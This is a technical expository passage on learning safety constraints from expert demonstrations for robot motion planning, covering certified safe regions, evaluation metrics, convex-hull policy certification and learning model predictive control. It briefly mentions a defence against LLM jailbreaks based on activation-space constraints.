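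The weaker assumption doesn't always lose so much information. In the room, the demonstration's two turns determine the left, right and bottom sides of the box even if the path is only locally optimal. The learner loses only the argument that the expert would have gone over the top of a low box, so h may be anything from just above 2 to 11. The certified region keeps its 84 units and the passage stays open, but the certified-unsafe region loses both of its units.

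The other example compared two families of possible costs for the expert:

Family A: c = Σₜ [ γ₁(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)² + γ₂(yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)² ], with both weights between −5 and 5

Family B: c = Σₖ Σₜ [ γ₁ₖ(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)²ᵏ + γ₂ₖ(yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)²ᵏ ], with k from 1 to 10 and all 20 weights between 0.001 and 5

Family A includes γ₁ = γ₂ = −1, the cost of an expert who wants the longest possible path. With this family, both certified regions were empty. With Family B, which excludes such an expert, the learner recovered the allowed and forbidden sets exactly.

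Before attributing a failure to the planner, one can leave the unknown constraint out of the KKT conditions and check whether some cost in the family still explains the demonstrations. If one does, the demonstrations give no evidence that anything is forbidden, and more of the same kind won't help, though a tighter range for the cost weights might. In their 2020 quadrotor experiment, Chou and colleagues restricted the weights to between 0.01 and 3, which excludes an expert who prefers detours.

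### Constraints that no demonstration can reveal

Some ambiguity remains however many demonstrations the expert gives. Zhang and colleagues proved this in the February 2026 version of their paper on interacting agents. They divide the unknown constraints into two groups, g₁ and g₂. Let K be the set of trajectories that satisfy the known constraints and g₁. Suppose that every trajectory in K also satisfies g₂ with room to spare:

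K ⊆ { ξ : g₂(ξ, θ*) < 0 }

By the theorem, any other θ that leaves g₁ unchanged and keeps g₂ strictly satisfied throughout K produces exactly the same set of possible demonstrations as the true θ*. A constraint that a path never touches drops out of the KKT conditions, so changing it does not affect which paths are optimal.

In their example, Agent 1 must stay at least 1 metre from Agent 2, and Agent 2 must stay at least 2 metres from Agent 1. The two are always at least 2 metres apart, so the learner can't tell whether Agent 1's own limit is 1 metre or 1.5.

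The ambiguity doesn't affect planning under the same known constraints. Any new plan that obeys the known constraints and g₁ lies in K, so it also satisfies g₂ for every θ covered by the theorem. These values of θ therefore can't remove any plan from the certified region or split the region in two. For example, if the agents keep 2 metres apart, it doesn't matter which smaller limit Agent 1 has.

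In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the "same known constraints" include the start and goal positions as well as the dynamics. A new task therefore changes K, so the condition has to hold for the new K too. It does in the two-agent example, because 2 metres is more than 1 metre wherever the agents start, but it may not in other cases. Suppose a known wall had always filled the passage in the room, and a second forbidden patch lay hidden inside the wall. The patch would not affect any plan until someone removed the wall.

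The effect of such a change depends on how the planner treats the ambiguity. Suppose Agent 1 meets a new partner with a limit of only half a metre. Any limit for Agent 1 up to 2 metres fits the old demonstrations. A certified-only planner would keep the full 2 metres, which is safe but may block a narrow crossing. A point-estimate planner that had estimated half a metre would violate Agent 1's true limit. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) discards candidate constraints that the demonstrations never touch, to avoid restricting the planner unnecessarily. By the theorem, discarding a constraint is harmless if tighter constraints always mask it and remain in force. It is riskier when the demonstrations merely happened not to touch the constraint.

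### Avoiding only what is certainly forbidden

When no certified path exists, the planner can fall back on avoiding only known obstacles and the certified-unsafe region. In the closed room, it would then take the straight line at y = 8. The robot reaches the goal if the top of the box is at y = 7 but hits the box if the top is at y = 9, and the demonstration provides no evidence for one height over the other.

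The fallback no longer guarantees that any undecided state on the path is allowed, and it sets no limit on how likely a violation is or how often one occurs. Even the label "not definitely unsafe" holds only for each state separately. On the grid of 25 cells, a path through both undecided cells avoids the certified-unsafe region, yet it is certain to violate the constraint, because at least one of the two is forbidden. One further query catches this:

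find θ in F such that g(p, θ) ≤ 0 for every state p on the path

If there is no such θ, every consistent constraint forbids some part of the path. If there is one, the whole path may be allowed, but the fallback can't show more than that. Stored boxes give an even weaker guarantee, because the extraction may have missed part of the certified-unsafe region, and a state outside all the stored unsafe boxes may lie in that part.

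The certified-unsafe region also tends to be thin. Every allowed state can in principle be certified, but not every forbidden state can. In 2018 Chou and colleagues proved that, unless a learner assumes a shape for the forbidden set, it can identify only the forbidden states that lie within one time step's travel of the set's edge. If the box in the room is 2 units wide and 5 high and the robot moves at most 0.5 units per step, a core of 1 by 4 units will always stay undecided.

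Failing to identify the core does no harm, since a robot with the same step length would have to land in the shell before reaching it. But the learner may not be able to identify the whole shell either. When the expert minimises path length, demonstrations don't reveal the forbidden states beside a long straight edge, because rerouting a demonstrated path through those states alone would not shorten it. Nothing then prevents an optimistic planner from crossing that edge.

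## Measuring the cost of staying inside the region

With the passage under the box open, the certified route from (1, 8) to (9, 8) turns at (4, 2) and (6, 2). Its length is

√(3² + 6²) + 2 + √(3² + 6²) = 6.71 + 2 + 6.71 = 15.42

If the top of the box is really at h = 7, the straight line at y = 8 is free and has length 8, so the robot travels 93 per cent further than it needs to.

The detour compares better with the best path when the box is taller. At h = 9, the best path goes over the box through (4, 9) and (6, 9) and has length 8.32. If h is above 10, no path goes over the box, so the detour is the best path. A certified-only planner takes the detour in all these cases.

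### Three measures

Path length alone doesn't describe how well a planner does on a set of tasks. It takes three measures, reported together:

- **Solved share:** the number of tasks for which the planner finds a plan, divided by the number of tasks that have an allowed path.
- **Cost ratio:** the cost of the plan divided by the cost of the best plan under the true constraint, averaged over the solved tasks.
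- **Violation rate:** the share of tasks in which the robot violates the true constraint.

Computing any of these measures requires knowing the true constraint, so they suit simulations and staged tests. The solved share leaves out impossible tasks because refusing those is correct. For example, if a wall fills the passage and the box reaches the ceiling, a planner is correct to find no way across.

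Suppose the robot makes the crossing many times in the open room, with the true height drawn evenly between 3 and 11. Three simple planners would then score as follows:

| Planner | Solved share | Mean cost ratio | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified-only | 100% | 1.79 | 0% |
| Optimistic, without sensors | 100% | 0.93 | 37.5% |
| Refuses every task | 0% | none | 0% |

The optimistic planner does best if we compare only cost. Its ratio is below 1, which is possible only because some of its paths are forbidden, since no allowed path can have a lower cost than the best allowed path. A planner that refuses every task does as well as the certified-only planner if we count only violations. In the closed room, the certified-only planner would also refuse this crossing.

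In the 2020 quadrotor test, a limit of 30 time steps ruled out every certified plan, so a planner restricted to certified plans would never have moved and would have had a perfect safety record as a result.

The violation rate also depends on its denominator. If a planner attempts two tasks out of ten and violates the constraint in one, its violation rate is 10 per cent of all tasks but 50 per cent of the tasks it attempted. A cautious planner looks safer when the rate is calculated over all tasks, simply because it attempts fewer of them.

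### What happens when unsolved tasks drop out

A cost ratio can be computed only for tasks that the planner solved, and a certified-only planner tends to fail on the tasks where staying inside the region adds the most cost. Leaving out its failures therefore understates its cost.

Suppose a planner is given ten tasks in the open room with h = 7. In six of them, the start and goal are on the same side of the box, and the straight line between them is certified. The other four are the crossing at y = 8. At the earlier example's top speed of 1 unit per second, the certified detour for this crossing takes longer than the 12-second limit. The planner solves only the first six tasks, and its mean cost ratio over those six is exactly 1.

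Now raise the limit to 16 seconds. The planner solves all ten tasks, and its mean cost ratio becomes

(6 × 1 + 4 × 1.93) / 10 = 1.37

The planner still solves every task it solved before, plus four more, yet its average ratio is worse. Reporting the share of tasks solved next to the ratio, 60 per cent before and 100 per cent after, makes the reason clear.

Two planners that solve different tasks can be compared on the tasks both solve, but this discards the evidence about the hard ones. Alternatively, each failure can be given a fixed penalty. In this example, any penalty above 1.93 ranks the two time limits correctly, but in general the ranking may depend on the penalty. The natural penalty is the actual cost of what happens after a refusal, such as a person having to carry the load.

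### A benchmark that a robot may be unable to reach

A cost ratio of 1 isn't always a fair target. In *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018) use the cost of the best plan as the benchmark when the obstacles are known, but note that a robot that discovers obstacles along the way generally can't match it. In their example there are no obstacles, so the best plan is to accelerate to top speed and head straight for the goal. A robot whose stopping distance exceeds its sensor range can't do this safely, because it couldn't stop in time if an obstacle appeared.

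Janson and colleagues therefore define a second benchmark, the cost of the lowest-cost path on which the robot can always still avoid everything it hasn't yet seen. No policy that relies only on its sensors for safety can do better. A planner with a certified region might, because some states in that region are allowed even though the robot hasn't seen them, so the benchmark would have to treat the region as already seen. The gap between the two benchmarks is the extra cost due to limited sensing, and only the rest is due to the planner.

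### The quadrotor maze

In 2020, Chou and colleagues measured the cost of certainty in a simulated maze. A quadrotor had to fly from the bottom of the maze to the top. It knew some of the obstacles in advance, and five demonstrations had revealed five more. The learner modelled each of these as a box with six unknown numbers, 30 in total. The demonstrations contained little information about the size of the boxes. A laser scanner detected obstacles within two metres. The cost of a flight was its control effort:

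c = Σₜ ‖uₜ‖²

Here uₜ is the control at time t. Doubling a command quadruples its cost, so hard braking and acceleration are expensive.

Chou and colleagues drew the true boxes uniformly from the consistent set and compared three planners: their earlier certified-only planner, an optimistic planner modelled on the method of Janson and colleagues, and their belief-based policy, which trades off a plan's cost against its probability of being safe.

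| Planner | Control effort (mean ± standard deviation) | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Certified-only | 6.29 | Around every box that the demonstrations leave possible |
| Belief-based | 1.28 ± 0.27 | To the right and upwards, then through an undecided gap |
| Optimistic | 5.51 ± 1.65 | Between the known obstacles, then back out |

The certified-only planner flew the same path whatever the true boxes were, so its cost did not vary. It never had to change its plan, but it also didn't take a shorter path when the scanner showed that one was open.

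The optimistic planner placed temporary goals two metres apart along the edge of the space it had seen and flew towards the best one, which took it into the direct passage between the known obstacles. It did not use the evidence from one demonstration that a box probably blocked that passage. It often had to turn round and look for another way, which added the effort of flying in, braking and flying out. Janson and colleagues designed their method to keep the robot from colliding with unseen obstacles, so a wrong guess in the maze wastes effort, whereas in the room without sensors it causes a violation.

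The belief-based policy avoided the direct passage for the reason the optimistic planner should have. It also avoided the left side, where another uncertain box might have created a dead end. On the right, it climbed high enough to clear every possible version of one box. This made the path longer, but let the quadrotor keep its speed up instead of approaching slowly to see whether it could cut through. Near the top, however, it risked flying through a gap that a further box was unlikely to fill, with contingency plans in case the gap was partly or completely blocked.

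These figures put a lower limit on the cost ratio, although Chou and colleagues compared the planners with one another and not with the best plan for each set of boxes. They constrained the belief-based policy never to collide, so each of its flights was an allowed path, and the best allowed path can't have cost more. The best plan therefore cost at most 1.28 on average. The certified-only plan cost at least 4.9 times the best plan's average cost, and the optimistic planner's flights cost at least 4.3 times as much. The figures don't show how close the belief-based policy came to the best plan.

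The certified-only cost is less than half a standard deviation above the optimistic average, so for some of the boxes drawn, the optimistic cost was probably higher than the certified-only cost.

Chou and colleagues drew the true boxes from the same uniform distribution that the belief-based policy used as its belief. This favoured the policy, because its probabilities were exactly right. Real obstacles needn't follow that distribution. If they tended to be large, the gap near the top would be blocked more often, and the policy would switch to its contingency plans more often, while the certified-only plan would still cost 6.29. In the same paper, they also describe a second belief, which gives larger boxes more weight and leads to more cautious paths. Planning with one belief and drawing the boxes from the other would show how much of the policy's advantage depends on its belief matching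 the true distribution.

The spread in the results comes from using different boxes in a single maze. That maze has a misleading dead end, which is the worst case for an optimistic planner. In the room with h = 7, the optimistic planner goes straight to the goal, with a cost ratio of 1.

### When a certified policy always exists

The planners in the maze certify states, whereas *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) certifies whole policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. The paper uses constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent collects rewards but must keep certain expected costs below fixed limits. These constraints don't forbid any state outright, so a driver might be allowed to exceed the speed limit occasionally, for example.

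The method describes each policy π by a list of averages f(π), such as how often the agent speeds or leaves the road, with later steps counting for less. Each expected cost J is a weighted sum of these averages, J(π) = φ · f(π), with unknown weights φ and an unknown limit ξ. The certified set H contains every policy whose averages are a mixture of those of the demonstrated policies π₁, …, πₖ:

H = { π : f(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ f(πᵢ), with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1 }

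Geometrically, H is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Every policy in it is safe, because for each constraint

J(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ J(πᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ ξ = ξ

The experts don't need to be optimal for this, and the learner doesn't need to know their goals. Lindner and colleagues also prove that H can't be larger without further assumptions, because for any policy outside it, some constraints and rewards make every demonstration optimal but that policy unsafe. H therefore plays the same role for policies as the certified region does for states.

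Unlike a certified region, though, H can't leave the planner without a solution in the environment where the experts gave the demonstrations, because every demonstrated policy belongs to H. The solved share is 100 per cent in principle, and the price of caution appears entirely as lost reward. Lindner and colleagues measure it as regret. With G(π) for the expected total reward of a policy on a given task,

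regret = (largest G(π) over all safe policies) − (largest G(π) over policies in H)

A difference works better than a ratio here because adding a constant to every reward would change the ratio without changing which policy is best.

Suppose the rule lets drivers speed at most 20 per cent of the time, and the demonstrations come from two drivers, who speed 0 and 10 per cent of the time. H then contains the policies that speed between 0 and 10 per cent of the time. On a task whose total reward is 5 plus 0.1 for each percentage point of speeding, the best safe policy earns 7 and the best certified policy earns 6, so the regret is 1. Adding a third driver who speeds 5 per cent of the time would not change the regret, but adding one who speeds 20 per cent of the time would reduce it to 0.

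### How fast the regret shrinks

Such extreme demonstrations arise naturally if the experts have varied aims and act optimally. When the reward is also a weighted sum of the averages, some corner of the true safe set is always optimal. The regret on a new task is therefore zero once some expert has demonstrated the corner that is best for it. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the experts' tasks, and corner v is the best one with probability P(v), then after k demonstrations

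probability of any regret ≤ Σᵥ P(v) (1 − P(v))ᵏ

This goes to zero as k grows. Lindner and colleagues derive a number of demonstrations that keeps the probability of regret below δ for a safe set with at most N corners, whatever the probabilities of the corners:

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

For four corners and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 349 demonstrations. If the four corners are equally likely, 11 are enough by the sum above, so the general formula can greatly overestimate the number needed. The number of corners can also rise steeply with the number of averages in f. In a simple test with a single state, the learner needed more demonstrations as the number of averages grew, but the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference.

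The paper extends the result to experts who merely choose better policies more often than worse ones. Expected regret still tends to zero, but the bound has no practical use because it requires more than 10¹⁸ demonstrations with four averages, a discount factor of 0.9 and a rationality parameter of 1.

This assumes that the learner knows the averages exactly. In practice it estimates them from recorded trajectories, so the estimated hull may extend slightly beyond the safe set. One remedy is to keep only the policies that lie in the hull for every plausible value of the averages. But with few trajectories, this smaller set can be empty, and the planner again has no certified plan.

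### Gridworlds and driving

Lindner and colleagues first tested the method on grids of 10 by 10 cells. Twenty goal cells gave a reward, and four constraints limited how often the agent could visit ten other cells. Over 100 random seeds, the certified policies were consistently safe, and their reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. Methods that inferred a reward function from the demonstrations and treated the constraints as penalties violated the constraints. On the paper's scale, the best safe policy scores 1, and a score above 1 means that a policy violates a constraint, just as a cost ratio below 1 does in the room.

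Planning inside a convex hull can gain little over copying the best demonstration. In the unchanged grid, an idealised imitator that picked whichever demonstrated policy earned the most on the new task did exactly as well as the certified method. This is because a weighted sum always reaches its maximum over a convex hull at a corner, and the corners of H are demonstrated policies. The regret in these grids is therefore the difference in reward between the best demonstration and the best safe policy.

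The certified method did better than the imitator when the grid changed. In one experiment, the demonstrations came from a grid where the agent moved at random 20 per cent of the time, and the policies were tested on a grid without that randomness. The certified policies stayed safe but the copied ones didn't. After such a change, however, membership of H no longer guarantees that a solution exists, because none of the demonstrated averages may be reproducible in the new environment.

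The second set of experiments used a simulated car at a four-way intersection. The constraints allowed speeding in up to 20 per cent of time steps, driving too close to other cars in up to 20 per cent, leaving the road in up to 10 per cent, and collisions in up to 5 per cent. A policy that counted as "safe" in this test could still collide occasionally, so its violation rate isn't comparable with the rate under a constraint that forbids all collisions.

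In the driving test, the learner could find policies that no expert had demonstrated. It described the car by nine quantities, including which way the car turned, but built the hull from only the four that the constraints limit. It could therefore certify driving straight on as safe from demonstrations of left and right turns. A hull built from all nine quantities would have excluded driving straight on, because every demonstration, and so every mixture of them, had a value of zero for going straight. As with the single box in the room, most of the certified set came from an assumption, here that the direction of travel doesn't affect safety.

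The certified policies were safe and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations, averaged over five random seeds. When the hull was small, the search sometimes failed to find any policy inside it, even though it contained the demonstrated policies. The car then stopped in front of the intersection, which was safe but earned a reward of 0. Lindner and colleagues included these zeros in the average reward and showed how often they occurred. If they had dropped those runs, the method would have appeared to need fewer demonstrations. Safety results alone would not have distinguished the method from a car that never entered the intersection.

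### Work since 2025

Several recent methods learn from safe experts without keeping a certified set. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) deals with experts who pursue different aims, as Lindner and colleagues did, and infers both their individual preferences and the constraints they share. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) gives each action one score that combines reward and safety, and deliberately trades caution against promising behaviour that may include unsafe steps. Under this trade-off, a higher reward is hard to interpret without the violation rate. Zhang and colleagues (2026) learn without unsafe data and report safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. They learn a single constraint, so their results don't measure how much reward would be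 lost by satisfying every constraint that fits the demonstrations.

Convex safe regions have also been used in language models. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learn a region with flat faces in the space of a model's internal activations. Computing an exact hull takes far too long in so many dimensions, so they train the faces on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Their region therefore lacks the guarantee that Lindner and colleagues prove. When the activations leave the region, the method moves them to a nearby point inside. Otherwise, it does not change the model's output. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, a 2026 follow-up, finds that cones tend to work better than flat faces for some categories of unsafe content.

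Chen and colleagues measured both safety and loss of performance on three language models by plotting the average success rate of nine kinds of attack against accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Their method kept the original accuracy and let through far fewer attacks than most of the alternatives. However, accuracy on exam questions only partly measures any loss of performance. Few such questions resemble a harmful request, so the test may miss harmless requests that fall just outside the learned region.

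## Planning for new starts and goals

The robot in the room is already planning for a new task. Its one demonstration ran from (1, 2.5) to (9, 2.5), but it now has to get from (1, 8) to (9, 8). If the robot shifted the demonstrated path up by 5.5 units to match the new start and goal, it would turn at (4, 7.5) and (6, 7.5) and hit the box if the top of the box was above y = 7.5. The constraint still applies because the box stays in the same place whatever the task. Chou and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2019 for learning constraints that many tasks share. An arm carrying coffee must not spill it, wherever the cup starts and has to go.

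Some constraints also carry over to new surroundings. In another 2019 experiment, Chou and colleagues gave a learner one path of a simulated vehicle through hilly terrain, where the vehicle would slip on any slope of 0.05 or more. The learner sorted slopes into bins 0.005 wide and recovered the limit exactly. Because the limit applies to slope rather than position, a robot with an elevation map of a different hillside could use it there.

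A certified-only planner can complete a new task only if the start, the goal and a route between them are all certified. Suppose that each task's start and goal are chosen independently and are equally likely to be anywhere in the room. With the passage under the box open, the certified region is connected, so a certified path exists whenever both points are certified, which happens in 0.84 × 0.84, or 71 per cent, of tasks. Walling up the passage reduces the certified area only from 84 to 80 per cent of the room, but it splits the region into two equal parts. Both points must then also lie on the same side of the column, so the share of tasks with a certified path drops to 0.4² + 0.4², or 32 per cent.

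### Penalties fitted to one task can fail on another

Many methods that learn from demonstrations represent a forbidden area as a penalty in the cost, but such a penalty may not transfer to new starts and goals. In the room, the demonstrated path has length 8.08, and the straight line through the box has length 8. A penalty of 0.1 for entering the box explains the expert's detour, because it raises the cost of the straight line to 8.1. Now suppose the robot knows that the top of the box is at h = 9 and plans the crossing at y = 8. The shortest path over the box has length 8.32, but the straight line still costs only 8.1, so the robot drives into the box. A larger penalty would prevent this, but any value above about 0.083 fits the demonstration equally well.

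In 2019, Chou and colleagues constructed two examples in which penalties that explained the demonstrations failed to keep new plans out of forbidden areas. In the first, a demonstration on a small grid went around a row of forbidden cells. They found penalties for those cells that made the demonstration optimal, but under the same penalties, the best path from a new start in the bottom right corner went through the row. Moving the goal had the same effect. In the second, the forbidden area was a square 4 units wide. The learner was given the square's exact location and only had to find the size of the penalty. A penalty of 0.15 per time step inside the square reproduced both demonstrations, but planning between other points could produce paths that cut through it. When the learner instead treated the square as an unknown constraint, it recovered the square exactly from the same two demonstrations,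 and its new plans stayed outside.

These examples show only how a penalty can fail, but the multi-agent comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that such failures can be common.

### Three transfer experiments from 2020

In their most elaborate transfer test, Chou and colleagues (2020) simulated a seven-joint arm working as a bartender. The arm had to bring a customer a drink from a cabinet or another bartender without spilling it, keep its whole body clear of the furniture, and stay out of a box-shaped zone around the customer. The zone also prevented large sweeping movements from the sides or above, which the customer might find aggressive.

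A person gave five demonstrations in virtual reality, trying to keep joint movements short. The learner took 17.2 seconds to find 15 numbers: three for the bar top, two for the cabinet, six for the allowed tilt of the hand and four for the zone around the customer. Human movements aren't exactly optimal, so the theorem that certified states are truly allowed didn't apply. Even so, the region certified as safe completely matched the true allowed set, and the region certified as unsafe matched the true forbidden set. The researchers' 2019 method learned the tilt limits fairly well but didn't learn that the bar top and the cabinet were forbidden.

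To plan new deliveries, the researchers extracted boxes from the certified region and gave them to CBiRRT, a planner that grows one search tree from the start and another from the goal while respecting limits on the hand's pose. The planner found new safe paths. However, the learner represented the arm's body by 18 points, so it could miss collisions on parts of the arm between those points.

In the second experiment, the arm moved a heavy object near some glassware. The centre of mass at the arm's hand had to satisfy

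0.5x² + 2y² − 2.2y + 0.505 > 0

The forbidden region is an ellipse centred at (0, 0.55), with half-widths of about 0.45 and 0.22. Two demonstrations were enough to recover the allowed and forbidden sets completely. Box extraction doesn't work for this kind of constraint, so the planner had to query states during the search. Chou and colleagues used STOMP, a planner that improves a path by trying random variations of it, and replaced its collision checker with the query. It found two new paths, one in 2 minutes and the other in 6.

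An average query took 0.073 seconds, so the two searches could have made at most about 1,600 and 4,900 queries in their planning time. In the bartending task, an average query took 16.4 seconds, so 1,600 queries would have taken more than seven hours, and extracting boxes beforehand was the only practical choice.

The third experiment simulated a quadrotor carrying a delicate load between buildings. Of the 23 unknown numbers, ten described two buildings, twelve limited the quadrotor's tilt and rate of rotation, and one limited its controls. The learner started with one box-shaped building and added a second when one could not explain the six computer-generated demonstrations. It then found all 23 numbers in 19.4 seconds. Chou and colleagues gave boxes from the certified region to a trajectory optimiser, which produced new safe flights. They plotted how much of each allowed set the learner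 had certified, but reported complete recovery only for the two arm tasks.

The arm experiments are easier than they look because the constraint was recovered completely. With no undecided states left, certified-only, optimistic and point-estimate planners all allow exactly the same paths. The experiments show that a few well-chosen demonstrations can determine a complicated constraint, which standard planners can then use. They don't test how well a robot handles a new task when part of the constraint is still unknown.

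A few illustrated plans don't establish a success rate. A planner that solved only a quarter of such tasks would still solve two out of two about 6 per cent of the time, and the illustrations in a paper aren't a random sample. For the glassware task, the theorem ensures that every state the query accepts is allowed, provided that the demonstrations were locally optimal, so the main unknown is how often the planner finds a path. The theorem doesn't cover the human demonstrations for the bartender task, so repeated trials would also have to measure violations.

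Later work has transferred more than a fixed set of forbidden states. In *Safe End-to-end Learning-based Robot Autonomy via Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control*, Chou (2022) also learned the order of the steps in a task, such as filling a cup, grasping it and delivering it. In one test, a formula learned from demonstrations in differently arranged environments with the same task structure guided a new plan. In another, a person demonstrated a delivery in virtual reality and a real arm carried it out. More recently, Zhang and colleagues planned new crossings for pairs of real robots, and in the 2026 work on keypoint constraints, the planner used limits learned from video.

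### Storing states with a known way to the goal

A robot may be unable to continue safely from a certified state, even though the state itself is allowed, as in the earlier braking example. A different kind of certificate avoids this problem by relying on earlier runs. If the robot once safely reached the goal from a state, including its speed, it can do so again.

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016) built a controller on this idea in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*. In model predictive control, a robot plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first, then replans from its new state. A short plan can lead into trouble just beyond its last step, as when a racing driver doesn't look as far as the next bend. Rosolia and Borrelli therefore required each plan to end in a state from which an earlier run had reached the goal.

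Let S be the set of all states visited in successful runs, and let Q(x) be the lowest cost that any of those runs incurred from x onwards. At each time step, the robot chooses N controls that solve

minimise h(x₀, u₀) + … + h(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + Q(x_N), with x_N in S

Here x₀ is the robot's current state and h is the cost of a single step, which is zero only at the goal. Every state and control in the plan must also obey the constraint. The method assumes that the model of the robot's motion is exact, that every run has the same start and goal, and that one successful run already exists. That first run can be slow, such as a lap driven by a racing car at low speed.

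Under these assumptions, the robot always has a valid plan:

1. At the start of a run, the robot can reuse the first N steps of the previous run. They obey the constraint and end in S.
2. Suppose the robot has a valid plan that ends in a stored state s. It carries out the first control and, because the model is exact, arrives where it expected to.
3. An earlier run went from s to the goal. The robot can follow the rest of its current plan and then copy the control that the earlier run used at s. This gives a new valid plan of N steps, which ends in the state that came after s in the earlier run, and that state is also in S.
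4. A valid plan at one time step therefore guarantees a valid plan at the next, and so on until the end of the run.

The same construction shows that the cost can't rise from one run to the next. Write V_t for the cost of the best plan at time t, including Q at its end, and h_t for the cost of the step the robot actually takes. The new plan leaves out the step just taken, and the step it adds at the end was already part of Q(s). The best plan at the next time step can't cost more than this one, so

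V_{t+1} ≤ V_t − h_t

Adding these inequalities over the whole run, with V falling to zero at the goal, shows that the run costs at most V₀. The previous run was itself one of the options for the first plan, so V₀ can't exceed that run's cost. Together,

cost of this run ≤ V₀ ≤ cost of the previous run

Suppose the robot in the room moves at most 1 unit per step, plans four steps ahead and minimizes its travel time. On its first run, it took 22 steps to go down to (1, 1), across to (9, 1) and up to (9, 8). On the second run, it follows the old path as far as (1, 4). From there it can reach (3, 1) diagonally in four steps instead of the first run's five, so the second run takes at most 21 steps.

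The method improves old paths but may miss a better one elsewhere. Even if the robot learned that the straight line at y = 8 was free, it would keep using the passage, because a four-step plan along that line wouldn't end in a stored state. Rosolia and Borrelli proved that, for convex problems and under some technical conditions, the runs converge to an optimal path. An obstacle makes the problem nonconvex, and they then expect only a local optimum.

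The 2016 simulations fit the theory. In a problem with a known optimum, the cost fell from 57.20 to 49.93 after one run and then settled at the optimal 49.92. In another problem, a car with limited acceleration had to drive around an elliptical obstacle and stop 54 units from its start. The first path took 39 time steps, and the next four runs took 21, 18, 17 and 16. A conventional solver that started from the 16-step path found no improvement.

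Choosing the end of each plan from a list of stored points makes the optimisation slow. For linear systems, *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017) replaced the points with a convex set, which makes each planning problem convex. This requires weighted averages of allowed states to be allowed too. The room doesn't meet that condition, because the midpoint between (2, 5) and (8, 5) lies in the undecided column.

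Rosolia and Borrelli also assumed that the robot knows the constraint. If it has only demonstrations, the certified region can replace the constraint, and the proof still holds. A run certified when the robot stored it remains certified as new demonstrations arrive, as long as the parameterization stays the same.

### Replacing the guarantee with estimates

Few real robots have an exact model of their own motion. In *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019) have the robot learn an approximate model from experience, using five neural networks whose disagreement indicates how uncertain the predictions are. Other networks estimate the remaining cost. The robot is unlikely to reach a stored state exactly, so SAVED accepts any plan that ends within a fixed distance of one.

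The robot then simulates each candidate plan several times with its learned model. It discards the plan if too many simulations violate the constraint, or if any simulation ends too far from the stored states. The user has to supply the constraint as a test of whether a given state is allowed.

A state can be unsafe even when it is close to a safe one. Suppose that in an earlier run the robot passed through (3.5, 7) moving right at 0.9 units per second and then stopped. With the same brakes as before, it needed 0.41 units to stop and had 0.5 before the column. If it moved right from the same place at 1.1 units per second, only 0.2 faster, it would need 0.61 units and couldn't stop in time.

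In 2019, Thananjeyan and colleagues tested SAVED on a da Vinci surgical robot, including on a knot-tying task. It succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in the first 50 training iterations, while the learning methods they compared it with succeeded less than 5 per cent. Success meant reaching the goal without violating the constraint, so fewer than 25 per cent of runs had violations. The success rate doesn't show how many failures were violations and how many were unfinished knots.

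*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adapted the approach to robots that observe the world through camera images. Measuring distances to stored images works poorly, and searching them takes longer as the collection grows. LS3 therefore compresses each image into 32 numbers and trains a classifier to tell states on successful runs from other states. A run can start in a good state and still fail, which would train the classifier to give that state a low score. To counter this, the training also raises a state's score when the next state scores well.

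Besides safe demonstrations, LS3 needs examples of constraint violations, for instance from earlier runs under human supervision. It uses them to train a second classifier that estimates whether a state violates the constraint. The planner limits the estimated probability of violation at each step separately, so the risk over a whole plan can be much higher. If each of ten steps had an independent 5 per cent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one would be about 40 per cent.

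Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 on three simulated tasks and a physical cable-routing task. They report that it learned more efficiently than earlier algorithms and consistently completed the cable task while satisfying the constraint. Both SAVED and LS3 keep the goal fixed and let the start vary only slightly, so their results measure improvement on one task rather than transfer to another.

### Extending stored runs to new starts and goals

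For linear systems, *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) showed that repeated runs can also enlarge the set of starts from which the controller works. In *ABC-LMPC* (2020), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues extended this to nonlinear systems and to new goals. They assumed a known constraint and a known model with random disturbances of limited size.

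A new start is acceptable if the robot can get from it to the stored states within the planning horizon, whatever the disturbances. To reach starts further away, the controller expands outwards in rounds. In each round, the robot begins at a stored state, moves towards the desired start, and must end back among the stored states. The next run starts from a state near the end of this excursion, from which the robot is known to be able to return. Once that run reaches the goal, the controller adds its states to the stored set.

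Suppose the robot in the room has only the demonstration from (1, 2.5) to (9, 2.5), can move 1 unit per step, and plans three steps ahead. It can't start from (1, 8) yet, because the nearest stored state is 5.5 units away. But it can start from (1, 5.5), which is exactly three steps from the demonstration. After that run, (1, 8) is only 2.5 units from a stored state, so the robot can start there too.

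For a new goal, ABC-LMPC reuses every earlier run that passed through that goal. It keeps the part of each run up to the goal and recalculates the remaining costs. For example, the demonstration in the room is also a run to (4, 2) if the robot can stop there. The demonstration never passes near (9, 8), so for that goal the controller has to build a new set of states outwards from (9, 8) until the set meets the old runs.

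Thananjeyan and colleagues proved that the ideal version of their method always satisfies the constraint, that the probability of being outside the goal tends to zero, that the expected cost from a given start doesn't rise between runs, and that the set of acceptable starts never shrinks. Their working version only approximates the ideal one. It estimates the stored set from five runs per iteration, accepts states close to a stored one, as SAVED does, and handles the constraint by penalizing violations heavily.

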